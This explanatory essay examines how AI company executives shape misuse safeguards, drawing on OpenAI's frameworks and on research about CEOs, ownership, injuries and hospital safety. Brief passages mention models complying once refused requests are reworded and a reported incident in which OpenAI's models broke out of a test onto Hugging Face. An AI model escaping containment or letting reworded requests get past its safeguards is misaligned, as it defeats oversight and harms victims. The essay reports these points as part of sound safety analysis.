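# How executive conduct shapes whether AI companies take model misuse seriously

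## What does taking misuse seriously involve, and how can an executive affect it?

Misusing an AI model means using it to harm others or break the law. Someone who gives an image model a colleague's holiday photo and asks for a nude is misusing it, as users of the chatbot Grok did to real people. A chatbot that gives a patient wrong advice also does harm, but nobody has misused it. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images among the well-documented kinds of misuse, but say that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited.

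Companies that build models try to limit misuse with safeguards, meaning any measures that prevent, detect or limit it, such as trained refusals, filters on requests and outputs, account bans, monitoring and staff review. People inside the company decide whether to build, test and repair these safeguards, and its leaders make or influence many of those decisions. How much the leaders' own conduct matters is an open question.

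### One launch decision

Suppose a company has built a tool that edits photos from typed instructions. Its engineers have written a filter meant to block requests to undress the person in the photo, but they have not yet tested whether users can get past it by rewording a refused request. A proper test would take three weeks, but the launch is on Thursday, and a rival released a similar tool last month.

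The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a draft of voluntary guidelines for developers of large general-purpose models. It uses sexual images of real people, made without their consent, as one of its standard examples of misuse. The institute advises developers to have evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it. They can get this evidence by red-teaming, in which testers play the abuser and try to get past the safeguard. If a developer cannot manage the remaining risk, the institute advises it to consider changing or delaying the release. The institute is cautious because models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply once someone reframes the request or adds text to it.

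It is harder for outsiders to see who makes the decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives an unusually detailed public account. It is a frontier safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Under the April 2025 version, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, then makes the go/no-go decision, accepts any remaining risk and funds the safeguards. The same person appoints the group's members and chair, and may decide without the group's participation. The board is the only body above the chief executive, and it may reverse a decision. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* placed a model in the highest risk tier for cybersecurity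 for the first time.

OpenAI's framework doesn't cover the photo editor because it applies only to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI leaves smaller harms to its other safety work. In a February 2025 progress report, OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that write the usage policies, monitor use and take enforcement action. Other developers also require more senior approval for more severe risks. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, NVIDIA sorts models into five risk levels. Engineering teams only document the results for models at the lowest level, while a business unit leader must approve a model at the fourth level and an independent committee must approve one at the fifth.

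Most frameworks focus on weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously, and Bengio and colleagues note that non-consensual intimate images receive less emphasis. So the head of the product will probably decide about Thursday, and the chief executive can take over the decision without triggering the formal reviews that a more dangerous model would need. Outsiders also have little influence, since there is no established mechanism for pre-release checks on a developer's decision to accept a risk.

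### Culture, climate, tone and control

The head of product's actions will depend partly on the company's safety culture, the shared beliefs and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals. If a junior tester can report on Wednesday that the filter is not ready, and can expect the launch to move, the culture is strong. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from disasters in other fields, similarly describes a culture in which a junior operator or pilot can override a senior one when safety requires it. The paper also warns against treating culture as a tool that managers can install like an operating system, so a chief executive cannot create a safety culture just by announcing one.

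Safety climate is narrower and easier to measure. It is the staff's shared perception of how much priority safety really has, and researchers measure it by survey. If thirty-five of forty engineers say their manager would not postpone a launch over an untested filter, the climate is poor, whatever the company has published. If the engineers split evenly, they may have no common climate, and their answers may depend on which manager they work for.

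Tone at the top means the priorities leaders convey through their statements, questions, rewards and example. A chief executive who opens every weekly meeting with user growth and never asks about abuse reports sets a tone without mentioning safety. Tone is easy to set in writing, which is a reason to be wary of written statements of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found some version of such statements in most of twelve developers' frameworks, yet eight developers scored 10% or lower on risk culture.

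A controlling owner has enough votes to choose a majority of the board. A founder with 60% of the ordinary shares has this control, and a founder with far fewer shares can have it if each share carries extra votes. In OpenAI's scheme, the board is the last check on the chief executive. A chief executive who is also the controlling owner can replace the people who provide that check.

### Four routes from an executive to a safeguard

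Executives affect how seriously a company takes misuse through money and staff, targets and rewards, what happens to people who object, and direct orders. They seldom work on filters themselves.

Money matters because filters need extra computing power and reviewers need salaries. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company introduced monitoring that adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A leader who approves such monitoring gives up computing capacity that could have served customers.

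Staffing is easier for outsiders to see but harder to interpret. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI's preparedness work, which informs decisions on whether and how to release models, had lost its dedicated permanent head after a series of reassignments and a departure. The company was by then advertising the post at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains. A vacancy or reorganisation is weak evidence by itself, because the same people may do the same work under another name. The number of reviewers per million requests would be more informative, but developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their monitoring.

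Targets and rewards can weaken a safeguard without anyone intending it. Suppose the photo editor's filter gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and blocks everything above 0.5. Some blocked requests are innocent, such as a swimwear shop retouching its catalogue, and those customers complain. If the head of product earns a bonus on weekly users, and the weekly figures include complaints but no count of abusive images, each review gives the team a reason to raise the threshold. Each increase reduces complaints but lets more abuse through. An executive can reverse the incentive by tying the bonus to abuse reports too.

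How executives treat employees who raise concerns affects whether bad news reaches anyone who can act on it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that companies protect and reward people who report problems, settle employees' concerns promptly through a formal process, and tell staff what the problems were. OpenAI's framework gives every employee a channel for raising possible violations, but a channel does not ensure that executives will heed a warning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the July 2026 break-in to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The warning concerned models acting on their own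 rather than misuse, but a tester with doubts about an image filter would depend on the same executives. Colleagues who learn of such a reply may not bother to report the next gap they find.

The quickest way for an executive to affect a company's response to misuse is to give a direct order. A chief executive can tell a team to drop a filter because it annoys users, or to switch off a feature immediately because people are abusing it. Since an executive can use the same power to loosen or tighten rules, concentrated authority could in principle make a company either worse or better at handling misuse.

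Outsiders can see some of these routes more easily than others. A message may record an order and newspapers may report a resignation, but a bonus formula usually stays private. Outsiders are therefore likely to overestimate how much executives do by giving orders and to miss what they do by setting targets.

### A yardstick for incident response

Even careful companies suffer misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that developers still cannot fully prevent their models from helping with well-known and plainly harmful acts. A single incident is therefore weak evidence about a company's leaders. How the company responds once misuse has come to light is better evidence, because by then the leaders know about the problem and can choose what to do. Companies' responses can be compared on four measures.

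| Measure | What to record | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledge | Time from the first credible report to the company's public admission that the misuse is happening | An automatic reply, or a promise to look into it |
| Time to contain | Time from the same report until ordinary users can no longer produce the harm | A ban on a few accounts while the method still works |
| Disclosure and help | Whether the company explains what failed and how many people it affected, and whether victims get a contact, removal of the material and records for the police | A general expression of regret |
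| Tested correction | Whether someone repeats the original requests, and reworded ones, after the repair and reports the result | A new rule that nobody has tried to break |

Most of this follows from existing guidance. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to assign clear responsibility for responding to incidents, plan how they would strengthen safeguards, consider withdrawing a model or returning to an earlier version, and share verified reports of misuse with others. It also suggests repeating red-teaming when a developer adds safeguards before a release, and the same reasoning applies to repairs made after release. OpenAI lists the time it takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) as one possible measure of whether safeguards work. The institute advises developers to consider drills for urgent cases of misuse, whereas OpenAI's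 2025 framework prioritised continuous red-teaming over drills.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* offers a partial template for disclosing misuse. It describes a process for tracking, investigating and publishing cases in which models behave in unwanted ways, and the company released it in September 2026 with six such reports. The framework covers the models' own conduct, and a counterpart for misuse would also need to address victims. The standard for taking misuse seriously should include help for victims because an image keeps circulating after the tool that made it has stopped working.

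The time a company takes to contain the harm and the time it takes to correct the problem both have to be measured from the first credible report by anyone, including a victim, a journalist or an outside researcher. If measurement started when management took notice, a company could score better by ignoring reports. The two times also need to be recorded separately. A company that switches off a feature within an hour has contained the harm quickly but has not corrected the problem, and an average would hide this.

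### What would count as evidence

To show that executive conduct predicts outcomes, a study needs a record of what leaders said and did beforehand, and a comparable measure of misuse or incident response across many companies, including those that never made the news. A study can also check whether a company's record changes when its leader does, which is a better test if the product, staff and market stay much the same. Documents can show the steps between conduct and outcome, such as a dated budget cut, followed by a smaller review team and then a slower response. Few companies build frontier models, so statistics on them alone will be thin, and the argument has to rest partly on larger bodies of evidence from other industries.

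Studies that look only at scandals can find a pattern where none exists. Suppose 60 of 100 companies have a chief executive who mocks safety rules in public, and ten companies suffer a scandal, six of them under such an executive. Mockery does not predict scandal here, because 54 of the 90 companies without a scandal, the same 60%, also have a chief executive who mocks the rules. A study of only the ten scandals would find that most of the leaders were mockers and could mistake this for a pattern. If nine of the ten scandals had instead occurred under mockers, their scandal rate would be 9 in 60, six times the rate of 1 in 40 for the rest. Calculating these rates requires data on the companies without scandals. Even with that data, misuse causes a scandal only if somebody notices it, and a company that looks hard for abuse will find more of it.

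Hindsight also distorts how people judge leaders. The executive who ships the photo editor on Thursday looks decisive if the filter holds and reckless if it fails, though the decision is the same. Documents from the time help, and the OpenAI e-mails are better evidence than recollections because they predate the break-in. But reporters had reason to look for such e-mails only after something had gone wrong, and similar warnings may remain unread at companies where nothing happened. The remedy is to have people who do not know what happened rate each leader's conduct from material that predates the outcome.

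Some causes also act on both the leader and the outcome, most obviously commercial pressure. Losing customers to a rival may both make a chief executive impatient and leave a filter untested. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who see the gap between AI's power and human control widening dangerously fast. *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, The New Voice of Ukraine's account of that story, adds that staff at both companies accuse management of putting the race above safety. These complaints concern powerful unreleased models, not misuse, but since the same grievance arises under two different chief executives, shared pressure is at least as plausible an explanation as similar personalities.

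Any OpenAI chief executive, cautious or not, would inherit a written framework that allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, must announce it, and must stay more protective than the rival.

Comparing leaders who face similar pressure removes only part of the difficulty, because pressure may also act through the leader. For example, investors may demand a launch date, the chief executive passes the demand on, and the team skips a test. Conduct would then predict the outcome very well, but replacing the chief executive might change little, since the successor would face the same investors and rivals.

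## Do chief executives measurably affect safety, and does more power enlarge the effect?

Workplace injuries are easier to study than AI misuse because thousands of employers must record them, so researchers can compare companies that face similar pressures under different chief executives. The comparison with AI is imperfect because injuries harm a company's own staff, while model misuse mostly harms outsiders. Pollution is closer to misuse in that respect, and economists have studied how a company's pollution record depends on who owns it.

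### From the chief executive to the shop floor

Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr (2016), in *Safety in the c-suite*, tested whether a chief executive's attitude to safety reaches frontline workers, many of whom never deal with the chief executive. They surveyed 229 members of top management teams, 1,398 supervisors and 2,714 frontline employees in 54 organisations in Saskatchewan, Canada. Tucker and Germain (2017), in *New Research*, add that 43% of the organisations were in the public sector, including health care, and 20% in manufacturing. The organisations ranged in size from 15 to 3,085 employees.

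The researchers asked different people about each link in the chain. Top managers rated their chief executive on behaviours such as considering safety when setting production schedules and giving safety staff the power they need. Supervisors rated the top managers' commitment to safety. Frontline employees rated their supervisors' support for safety and reported their own injuries. If one person had answered every question, how much they liked their employer could have skewed all the answers in the same direction and made the links look connected when they weren't.

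When top managers saw the chief executive as committed to safety, supervisors tended to see top managers as committed too, and employees tended to report supportive supervisors. Employees with supportive supervisors reported fewer injuries. The chief executive's influence was indirect, which Tucker and Germain contrast with the "romance of leadership", the belief that a leader's charisma directly produces an organisation's successes and failures.

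*Leading to Safety* (Tucker, 2016), a report for WorkSafe Saskatchewan, gives correlations for a partly overlapping set of up to 65 organisations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. The chief executive's commitment, as rated by top managers, correlated at 0.63 with top management's commitment, 0.42 with supervisors' commitment and −0.33 with lost-time injuries, which keep people off work. These are simple correlations between organisations' average scores and do not come from the model of the 54 organisations.

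Squaring −0.33 gives 0.11, so the chief executive's commitment is associated with about 11% of the variation in lost-time injuries. That figure is imprecise because the sample had at most 65 organisations, and the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.1 and −0.5. Tucker also found no link between commitment and minor injuries among 102 organisations, which surprised him. Perhaps employees at careful workplaces report small injuries that others ignore, but this is a guess.

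Tucker had two consecutive years of surveys from 31 organisations. The chief executive's commitment in the first year had a correlation of −0.35 with lost-time injuries in the second, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. These surveys at least measured commitment before the injuries occurred. The study of the 54 organisations is a snapshot, so top managers may have given the chief executive credit after a year without accidents.

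A more serious weakness is that the organisations in the sample volunteered. Most of those in the wider project had signed a public safety charter. When Tucker's team posted about 1,000 invitations to organisations that had not signed, about 1% responded. Leaders who despise safety rules probably stayed away, so the researchers could learn little about them.

Covering safety in top managers' performance reviews may have some of the same effect as a chief executive's commitment to safety, and the practice can continue after the chief executive leaves. Where reviews covered safety, top management supported it strongly even under a chief executive rated low for ethical leadership. In the two-year data, such reviews correlated at −0.42 with later lost-time injuries, slightly stronger than the correlation for the chief executive's own commitment.

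### How an effect shrinks along the way

A chief executive can influence every link in the chain that leads to injuries and still barely change the number of injuries. In a hypothetical industry, companies average 40 injuries a year, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 10. One company hires a chief executive whose commitment to safety is one standard deviation above average. Each group in the chain passes on only part of that extra commitment.

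| Link (invented figures) | Share passed on | What remains, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive to top managers | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Top managers to supervisors | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Supervisors to employees' behaviour | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Employees' behaviour to injuries | 0.3 | 0.045 |

The last figure means the company can expect 0.45 fewer injuries a year, or about one fewer every two years. Researchers who surveyed 54 such companies would have a fair chance of detecting each link, but almost no chance of detecting the total effect by relating chief executives directly to injury counts.

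Multiplying the correlations captures only the influence that passes down the chain. A chief executive can also change the workplace without persuading any supervisors, by cutting the maintenance budget or speeding up the production line. In Tucker's 65 organisations, the correlations for the successive links are 0.63, 0.82 and −0.47, which multiply to −0.24. The direct correlation is a little stronger, at −0.33. Influence that bypassed the chain would explain the difference, but so could chance in a sample this small.

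At an AI company, the chain from the chief executive to a safeguard can be very short, since an engineer alone can carry out an order to switch off a feature. Surveys of frontline injuries may therefore understate how much an AI chief executive can affect a safeguard.

### Injuries also change the climate

Tucker's chain starts with attitudes and ends with injuries. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis to examine the order of events. Earlier researchers had often surveyed employees about safety climate and compared the answers with injuries from the preceding months or years, although the climate at the time of a survey cannot have caused earlier injuries. Beus and colleagues separated those studies from the ones that counted injuries after the survey.

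The pooled correlation between a group's safety climate and its later injuries was −0.24, and the correlation between injuries and later climate was −0.29. So a good climate predicts fewer injuries, and injuries predict a worse climate. The second relation makes sense, since employees who see a colleague get hurt have reason to doubt how seriously the company takes safety.

Causation between safety climate and injuries probably runs both ways. Beus and colleagues conclude that injuries predict climate better than climate predicts injuries, but the evidence for that ranking is thin. The two figures come from only 11 and 10 samples, and their margins of error overlap widely. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke, which they discuss, found the opposite order, though it mixed individual employees' perceptions with those of whole groups.

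The link between climate and later injuries also varies widely in strength. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation ranges from −0.65 in some settings to 0.18 in others, so in some workplaces a good climate may not predict fewer injuries. Climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over longer periods. Employees' perception of management's commitment to safety was the most robust predictor among the components of climate, which supports Tucker's decision to start with top executives.

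Because this relation runs both ways, only a staff survey taken before an incident could show that a poor safety climate came first. After users make headlines by abusing a company's image model, employees will probably rate the company's safety climate poorly, even if they thought well of it a month earlier.

Official injury counts have a different problem, which is underreporting. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that employees fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or losing a reward. A chief executive who punishes bad news could therefore run dangerous plants with excellent safety records. Tucker's reliance on what employees told researchers is usually a weakness, but it helps here because the employees were not reporting to their boss.

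### Comparing one chief executive with another

Surveys don't show whether a safety-minded chief executive makes a company safer or a safe company makes its chief executive look good. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying something about the executive that the company cannot have caused. In *Shaped by the Storm*, Michel Magnan, Yetaotao Qiu and Yu Wang used childhood exposure to natural disasters. According to Concordia University's *CEOs who have lived through natural disasters tend to prioritize safer workplaces*, they tracked more than 500 chief executives of large listed US companies between 2002 and 2011 and identified the counties where these executives had lived between the ages of five and 15.

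The researchers write in Claims Journal that they counted chief executives as exposed if the economic damage from disasters in their home counties fell in the top tenth. They then compared companies' government injury records, adjusted for hours worked. Companies under exposed chief executives reported about 24% fewer injuries than comparable companies.

The comparison controlled for company size, industry, financial pressure and union strength, as well as the chief executive's age, gender and authority. Its main advantage is timing, since a factory's injury rate in 2005 cannot have caused a flood in 1955. But a board that already values safety may prefer a certain kind of chief executive. Counties that suffer severe disasters may also differ from others in wealth or available work, and growing up there could shape a child in ways unrelated to the disaster.

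Magnan and his co-authors suggest that early adversity fosters empathy and a sense of responsibility. They also found changes in the companies, including more investment in health and safety programmes and lighter workloads, and they report that a general dislike of risk does not explain the result. *Shaped by the Storm* treats severe exposure as a single category, but *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving* found that chief executives who had lived through fatal disasters without extremely bad consequences ran their companies more aggressively, while those who had seen the worst were more conservative.

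Any benefit may extend beyond a company's workers. *CEO Early-Life Disaster Experience and Environmental Performance* (2025) links a chief executive's direct experience of disasters to a stronger focus on environmental issues, which mostly put people outside the company at risk.

Zhang, Molchanov and colleagues (2025), in *Leading safely*, compared generalist chief executives, whose varied careers have given them skills that transfer between industries, with other chief executives. Companies run by generalists had injury and illness rates 12.72% lower, relative to the sample average. The gap was larger at companies that were short of finance or faced intense competition. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower rates to lighter workloads, better information inside the company and the hiring of fewer inexperienced workers.

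Zhang and colleagues used several statistical methods to reduce the risk that something else explained the gap. Still, a chief executive's career is harder to treat as random than a flood, because generalists choose which companies to join, and boards may look for generalists when a company is changing in other ways. The average also has exceptions. Zhang and colleagues mention Elon Musk as a well-known generalist whose rocket company, SpaceX, has faced scrutiny over its safety record.

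Researchers have linked many other traits of chief executives to injuries. In Zhang and colleagues' review of this work, overconfident chief executives have worse safety records, and some kinds of share-based pay may encourage violations. Chief executives who seem greedy have better records, apparently because they fear what they would lose in a safety failure. This last result suggests that a chief executive doesn't have to be kind to run a safe company.

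The number of traits tested is a reason for caution, because if researchers test twenty traits that have no effect, one will, on average, pass the usual 5% significance test by luck. The disaster and generalist studies also use injury records from the same US agency for the same ten years, so they do not confirm each other independently. They make it more plausible that chief executives affect injuries, but they don't justify applying the 24% or 12.72% figures to another industry.

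Both percentages are far larger than the effect in the invented chain. If they are roughly right, these executives probably did more than set an example. A chief executive can change hiring, workloads and safety budgets without winning over each layer of management.

### What power adds

Magnan and his co-authors found the strongest relation between childhood disasters and workplace safety where the chief executive had more power relative to the board. The relation was also stronger where the company was under intense pressure to meet earnings targets and where unions were weaker. Magnan told Concordia University that less powerful chief executives back down when their boards argue that safety raises costs and lowers profits. A powerful chief executive who believes in safety can go ahead anyway.

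The union result fits the same explanation. A strong union will press for safe conditions whoever runs the company, so the chief executive's character affects safety less than it would if neither the union nor the board pushed back.

This is evidence that power enlarges an executive's effect, but only for chief executives whom the researchers expected to care more about safety than most. They did not test whether power made companies more dangerous under chief executives whom they expected to care less. The logic suggests that it would, since a powerful chief executive can overrule a careful board as easily as one unwilling to spend on safety.

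Power over a board is also weaker than control of a company. Shareholders can still vote out the directors who defer to a dominant chief executive, but they cannot outvote a controlling owner, such as Musk at SpaceX. Research on controlling owners deals mostly with pollution.

### Two theories of the controlling owner

Economic theory gives opposite predictions about concentrated ownership. Kwok, Spiro and van Benthem argue in *Firm Ownership and Pollution* (2025) that large shareholders want a company to spend less on avoiding pollution than small shareholders do, because large shareholders bear more of the lost profit but breathe the same air as everyone else.

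Suppose a filter would cost a factory $10 million and spare a city of one million people $50 million of harm, or $50 each. A resident who owns one millionth of the factory would lose $10 and gain $50, so they would want the filter. A resident who owns 40% of it would lose $4 million and gain the same $50.

A shareholder who owns a fraction *s* of the company gains from the filter if *s* × *C* is less than *B*/*N*, where *C* is the cost, *B* is the total benefit and *N* is the number of people who share it. When *s* equals 1/*N*, the shareholder gains if *C* < *B*, which is also when the filter is worthwhile for the city as a whole. As the stake rises above 1/*N*, the owner's financial interest differs more from the city's.

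The owner of 40% may want the filter anyway, out of concern for the neighbours. The economists Hart and Zingales argued in 2017 that a company with a single owner is more likely to act on such concern. When thousands of people own a company, none of them feels very responsible for what it does, and a board that sacrifices profit to be clean risks a takeover. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift", which a controlling owner is free to resist.

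If an owner's control is harmful in itself, companies with a controlling owner should do worse on safety whatever the owner believes. If control instead magnifies the owner's values, these companies should do better than others when the owner cares about safety and worse when the owner does not.

### What happens when ownership changes hands

Berrone, Cruz and colleagues (2010), in *Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures*, compared 194 listed US companies that had to report their emissions between 1998 and 2002. The family-controlled companies had a better environmental record, particularly at the local level, whether or not the chief executive belonged to the family. Berrone and colleagues attribute this better record to "socioemotional wealth", the non-financial value a family gets from its company, such as a good reputation.

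In companies without family control, share ownership by the chief executive was associated with a worse record. This is consistent with Kwok and colleagues' arithmetic, since a larger stake gives the chief executive more profit to lose. Controlling families also had profit to lose, but they were restrained by having to live with their neighbours' opinion of them. That restraint may be weaker at an AI company, because victims of AI misuse are scattered and mostly strangers to the owner.

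*Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) compared US companies' greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016. Independent private companies emitted about a third less than public ones, after adjustments for industry, state, size and other characteristics. They were also less likely to incur penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency. The difference in emissions remained when Shive and Forster matched each private company with the public company in the same industry closest to it in size.

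Private companies owned by private equity firms, which buy companies to resell them at a profit, emitted about as much as public ones. Private equity owners also have firm control, so control alone cannot explain why independent companies emitted less. An independent company also need not have one person in charge; the most common type of private energy company in the sample was the cooperative, which its customers own. Among public companies, Shive and Forster found lower emissions at those with larger boards and more mutual fund ownership, which suggests that oversight helps.

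Chen and Wittry (2025), in *Production and Externalities*, compared individual US coal mines before and after their ownership changed, because a comparison between companies could reflect other differences between them. When a mine's owner went from private to public, which spreads the shares among many people, the mine's output rose by 11% and its safety violations by 33%. The increases began in the year of the change. They were concentrated in companies whose ownership became most dispersed and in those that used bonuses more.

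Chen and Wittry explain the pattern through pay. Shareholders who each own a small stake find it hard to monitor managers, so the company ties managers' pay to performance instead, and managers push the mines to produce more. A head of product whose bonus depends on weekly users has a similar reason to loosen an image filter. The increases were smaller where mines had unions, where safety enforcement was stricter, or where the company had an independent board.

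A company's decision to go public might still coincide with other changes, so Chen and Wittry looked for a change that companies had not chosen. In the mid-2010s the governments of California and Norway made two large public funds sell their shares in producers of thermal coal, which power stations burn, but not in producers of metallurgical coal, which is used to make steel. Output and safety violations then rose only at the thermal coal producers. These companies also raised the profit that managers had to reach to earn a bonus.

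Losing a controlling owner or an attentive large investor made mines more dangerous. This is the strongest causal evidence in the ownership research, and it counts against the idea that concentrated control is always harmful. The earlier owners need not have cared about miners. They may simply have watched their managers closely, which made heavy bonuses unnecessary.

Investors' values can also influence companies without anyone giving an order. Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) found that companies cut their carbon emissions when environmentally minded public pension funds held more of their shares. They found no evidence that these funds had brought more shareholder proposals or voted against directors more often, so managers may have been trying to anticipate what their shareholders wanted. Managers can do this more easily when a company has one dominant owner who often speaks in public.

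### Does control magnify good and bad values equally?

*Controlled Firms, Preferences, and Carbon Emissions* (Dyck, Lins and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing the two possibilities against each other. The May 2026 version compares self-reported emissions for 2023 and 2024 from 3,769 non-American companies in 35 countries. Families controlled 42% of the companies.

To measure what the families valued, the researchers had a language model search public sources for five kinds of behaviour outside the company: donations to environmental causes, public advocacy, participation in environmental organisations, green personal investments and support for environmental policies. The measure is imperfect, since a family can donate to a nature charity just to improve its image.

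A controlling family's environmental values mattered for its company's carbon emissions, but the effect was uneven. Companies under families with weak environmental preferences emitted about 25% more carbon than companies without a controlling owner, while those under families with strong preferences emitted about the same as companies without one.

The committed families did neither worse nor better, which fits neither the theory that control is equally harmful under every owner nor the theory that it only magnifies the owner's values. Dyck and colleagues suggest that controlling owners are tempted to take company money for themselves, which leaves less for cleaner equipment, so an owner's good intentions first have to make up for that loss.

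The finding calls for caution because it has not been stable. The online record of Dyck and colleagues' paper still lists a more favourable key finding, apparently from an earlier draft, that family-controlled firms take carbon emissions seriously and manage the risk well. Ginglinger's (2026) literature review, *Are Family Firms Greener?*, is also more favourable. Ginglinger argues that family firms look average or poor on environmental ratings because ratings reward disclosure and these firms disclose little. The review finds that they do better in studies of actual emissions or green innovation.

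Dyck and colleagues also study actual emissions and find no such advantage. They suspect that selective disclosure distorted earlier results. Only 18% of the companies that met their size threshold reported emissions in 2010, compared with 86% in 2024, and the estimates researchers used for the rest could have made the dirtier companies look cleaner than they were.

The dispute is about the average family company, which may be the wrong thing to study. Ginglinger cites research that places family businesses among both the best and the worst in areas such as innovation and social conditions. Suppose five family companies emit 50 tonnes each, five others emit 150, and ten companies without a controlling owner emit 100 each. Both groups average 100 tonnes, so a researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that family control makes no difference.

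Owners' environmental preferences seem to lower emissions only where cuts are cheap. Dyck and colleagues found that where cuts were probably cheap, companies controlled by families with strong environmental preferences emitted 10% to 24% less than companies without a controlling owner. Where cuts were probably expensive, family-controlled companies emitted about 20% to 50% more, whatever the family's preferences. The researchers could estimate costs only by country and industry, and they call this evidence suggestive.

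If the same holds for AI, a controlling owner who dislikes abuse will readily approve a cheap safeguard, such as blocking a few obvious phrases. Costly monitoring or a delayed launch would test the owner's values much more.

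## What have hospitals learned about leaders and patient safety?

Researchers who study mines and listed companies can only observe how executives behave. In hospitals they have run experiments, randomly choosing which wards or hospitals senior managers would visit to ask about safety. Public inquiries have also examined in detail what hospital leaders did when staff warned them of danger, which is harder to learn about private companies.

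### The view from the ward and from the top

Singer, Lin and colleagues (2009), in *Relationship of Safety Climate and Safety Performance in Hospitals*, compared staff surveys of safety climate at 91 US hospitals with the hospitals' patient safety indicators, which use discharge records to count possibly avoidable complications such as blood clots after surgery. Hospitals with a better safety climate had fewer of these complications. Frontline staff's answers predicted the complications, but senior managers' answers did not.

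Nurses may be better judges because they know whether the ward had enough staff last night, while an executive may know only that a staffing policy exists. Another possible explanation is that a hospital has far fewer executives than nurses, so the executives' average is based on fewer answers and varies more by chance, which weakens any correlation.

The study's main weakness is that it observed hospitals without changing anything in them, so complications may have worsened the climate, as injuries seem to do in other workplaces. Discharge records also depend on how carefully staff enter complications, so a diligent hospital can look worse than a careless one.

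### How an executive walk-round works

If executives can't see safety problems well from their offices, one obvious remedy is the executive walk-round, in which a senior manager visits a ward and asks the staff what could hurt patients. *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes* (Thomas, Sexton and colleagues, 2005) tested the practice at a 711-bed teaching hospital in Texas.

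The six participating vice presidents and assistant vice presidents first went over the questions with the hospital's patient safety officer. Each then visited the units they supervised three times, about four weeks apart, for 30 to 60 minutes each time. The safety officer and someone from the performance improvement department came along.

The executive opened by telling staff that safety was a priority, that their comments would stay confidential and that nobody would get into trouble for revealing an error. The executive then asked whether there had been any near misses (events that almost harmed a patient), what was likely to cause the next harm and what leaders could do to make the work safer. At the end, the executive asked everyone to describe the session to two colleagues who had missed it.

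The hospital then sorted the suggestions into 12 themes, including illegible medication orders and beds with faulty wheel locks. It dealt with eight of the themes before the researchers' final survey and told staff at meetings what it had changed.

Thomas and colleagues randomly assigned 11 hospital units to receive walk-rounds by executives and 12 to carry on as usual. Afterwards, nurses rated the safety climate almost the same in both groups, with an average of 78.33 out of 100 in the visited units and 77.93 in the others. The researchers had hoped that nurses who attended the walk-rounds would influence those who did not, but they found little sign of this.

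Nurses who attended a session did give higher scores, averaging 81.01, compared with 74.88 for nurses in the comparison units who had not attended one. But nobody assigned individual nurses to attend. The executives came only during the day, and busy or reluctant nurses could stay away, so the gap may partly reflect what day and night staff already thought of management.

The two results are compatible. About a third of the nurses who answered the final survey in the visited units had attended a walk-round. If attending raised a nurse's score by six points and had no effect on anyone else, the unit's average would rise by only two. The published figures imply a margin of error of about four points either way, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of that size. The trial shows that three visits did not greatly change a ward, but it does not show that walk-rounds are useless.

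The trial took place in one hospital, left out doctors and measured attitudes instead of harm to patients. Meeting an executive can improve a nurse's opinion of the hospital's executives without making patients any safer.

### Asking about problems without solving them

Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, reported a larger experiment with a less favourable result. (Anita Tucker is not the Tucker who surveyed employers in Saskatchewan.) They randomly chose 24 hospitals from a random sample of 92 across the United States and asked them to run an 18-month programme of visits by managers. The other 68 served as the comparison group. Random selection matters here because earlier success stories came from hospitals whose managers had wanted to try walk-rounds. Tucker and Singer mention an earlier project in which only two of seven hospitals kept up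 their visits for three years. Those two reported a better safety climate, and nobody reported results for the other five.

The programme was more demanding than the one in Texas. Four senior managers, such as the chief executive and the heads of medicine and nursing, each spent 30 minutes to two hours watching a different part of the work in one area, such as the emergency department. They also held an open meeting with its staff. Managers and staff representatives then met to decide which problems to tackle and who would be responsible. After about three months, the managers moved on to another area.

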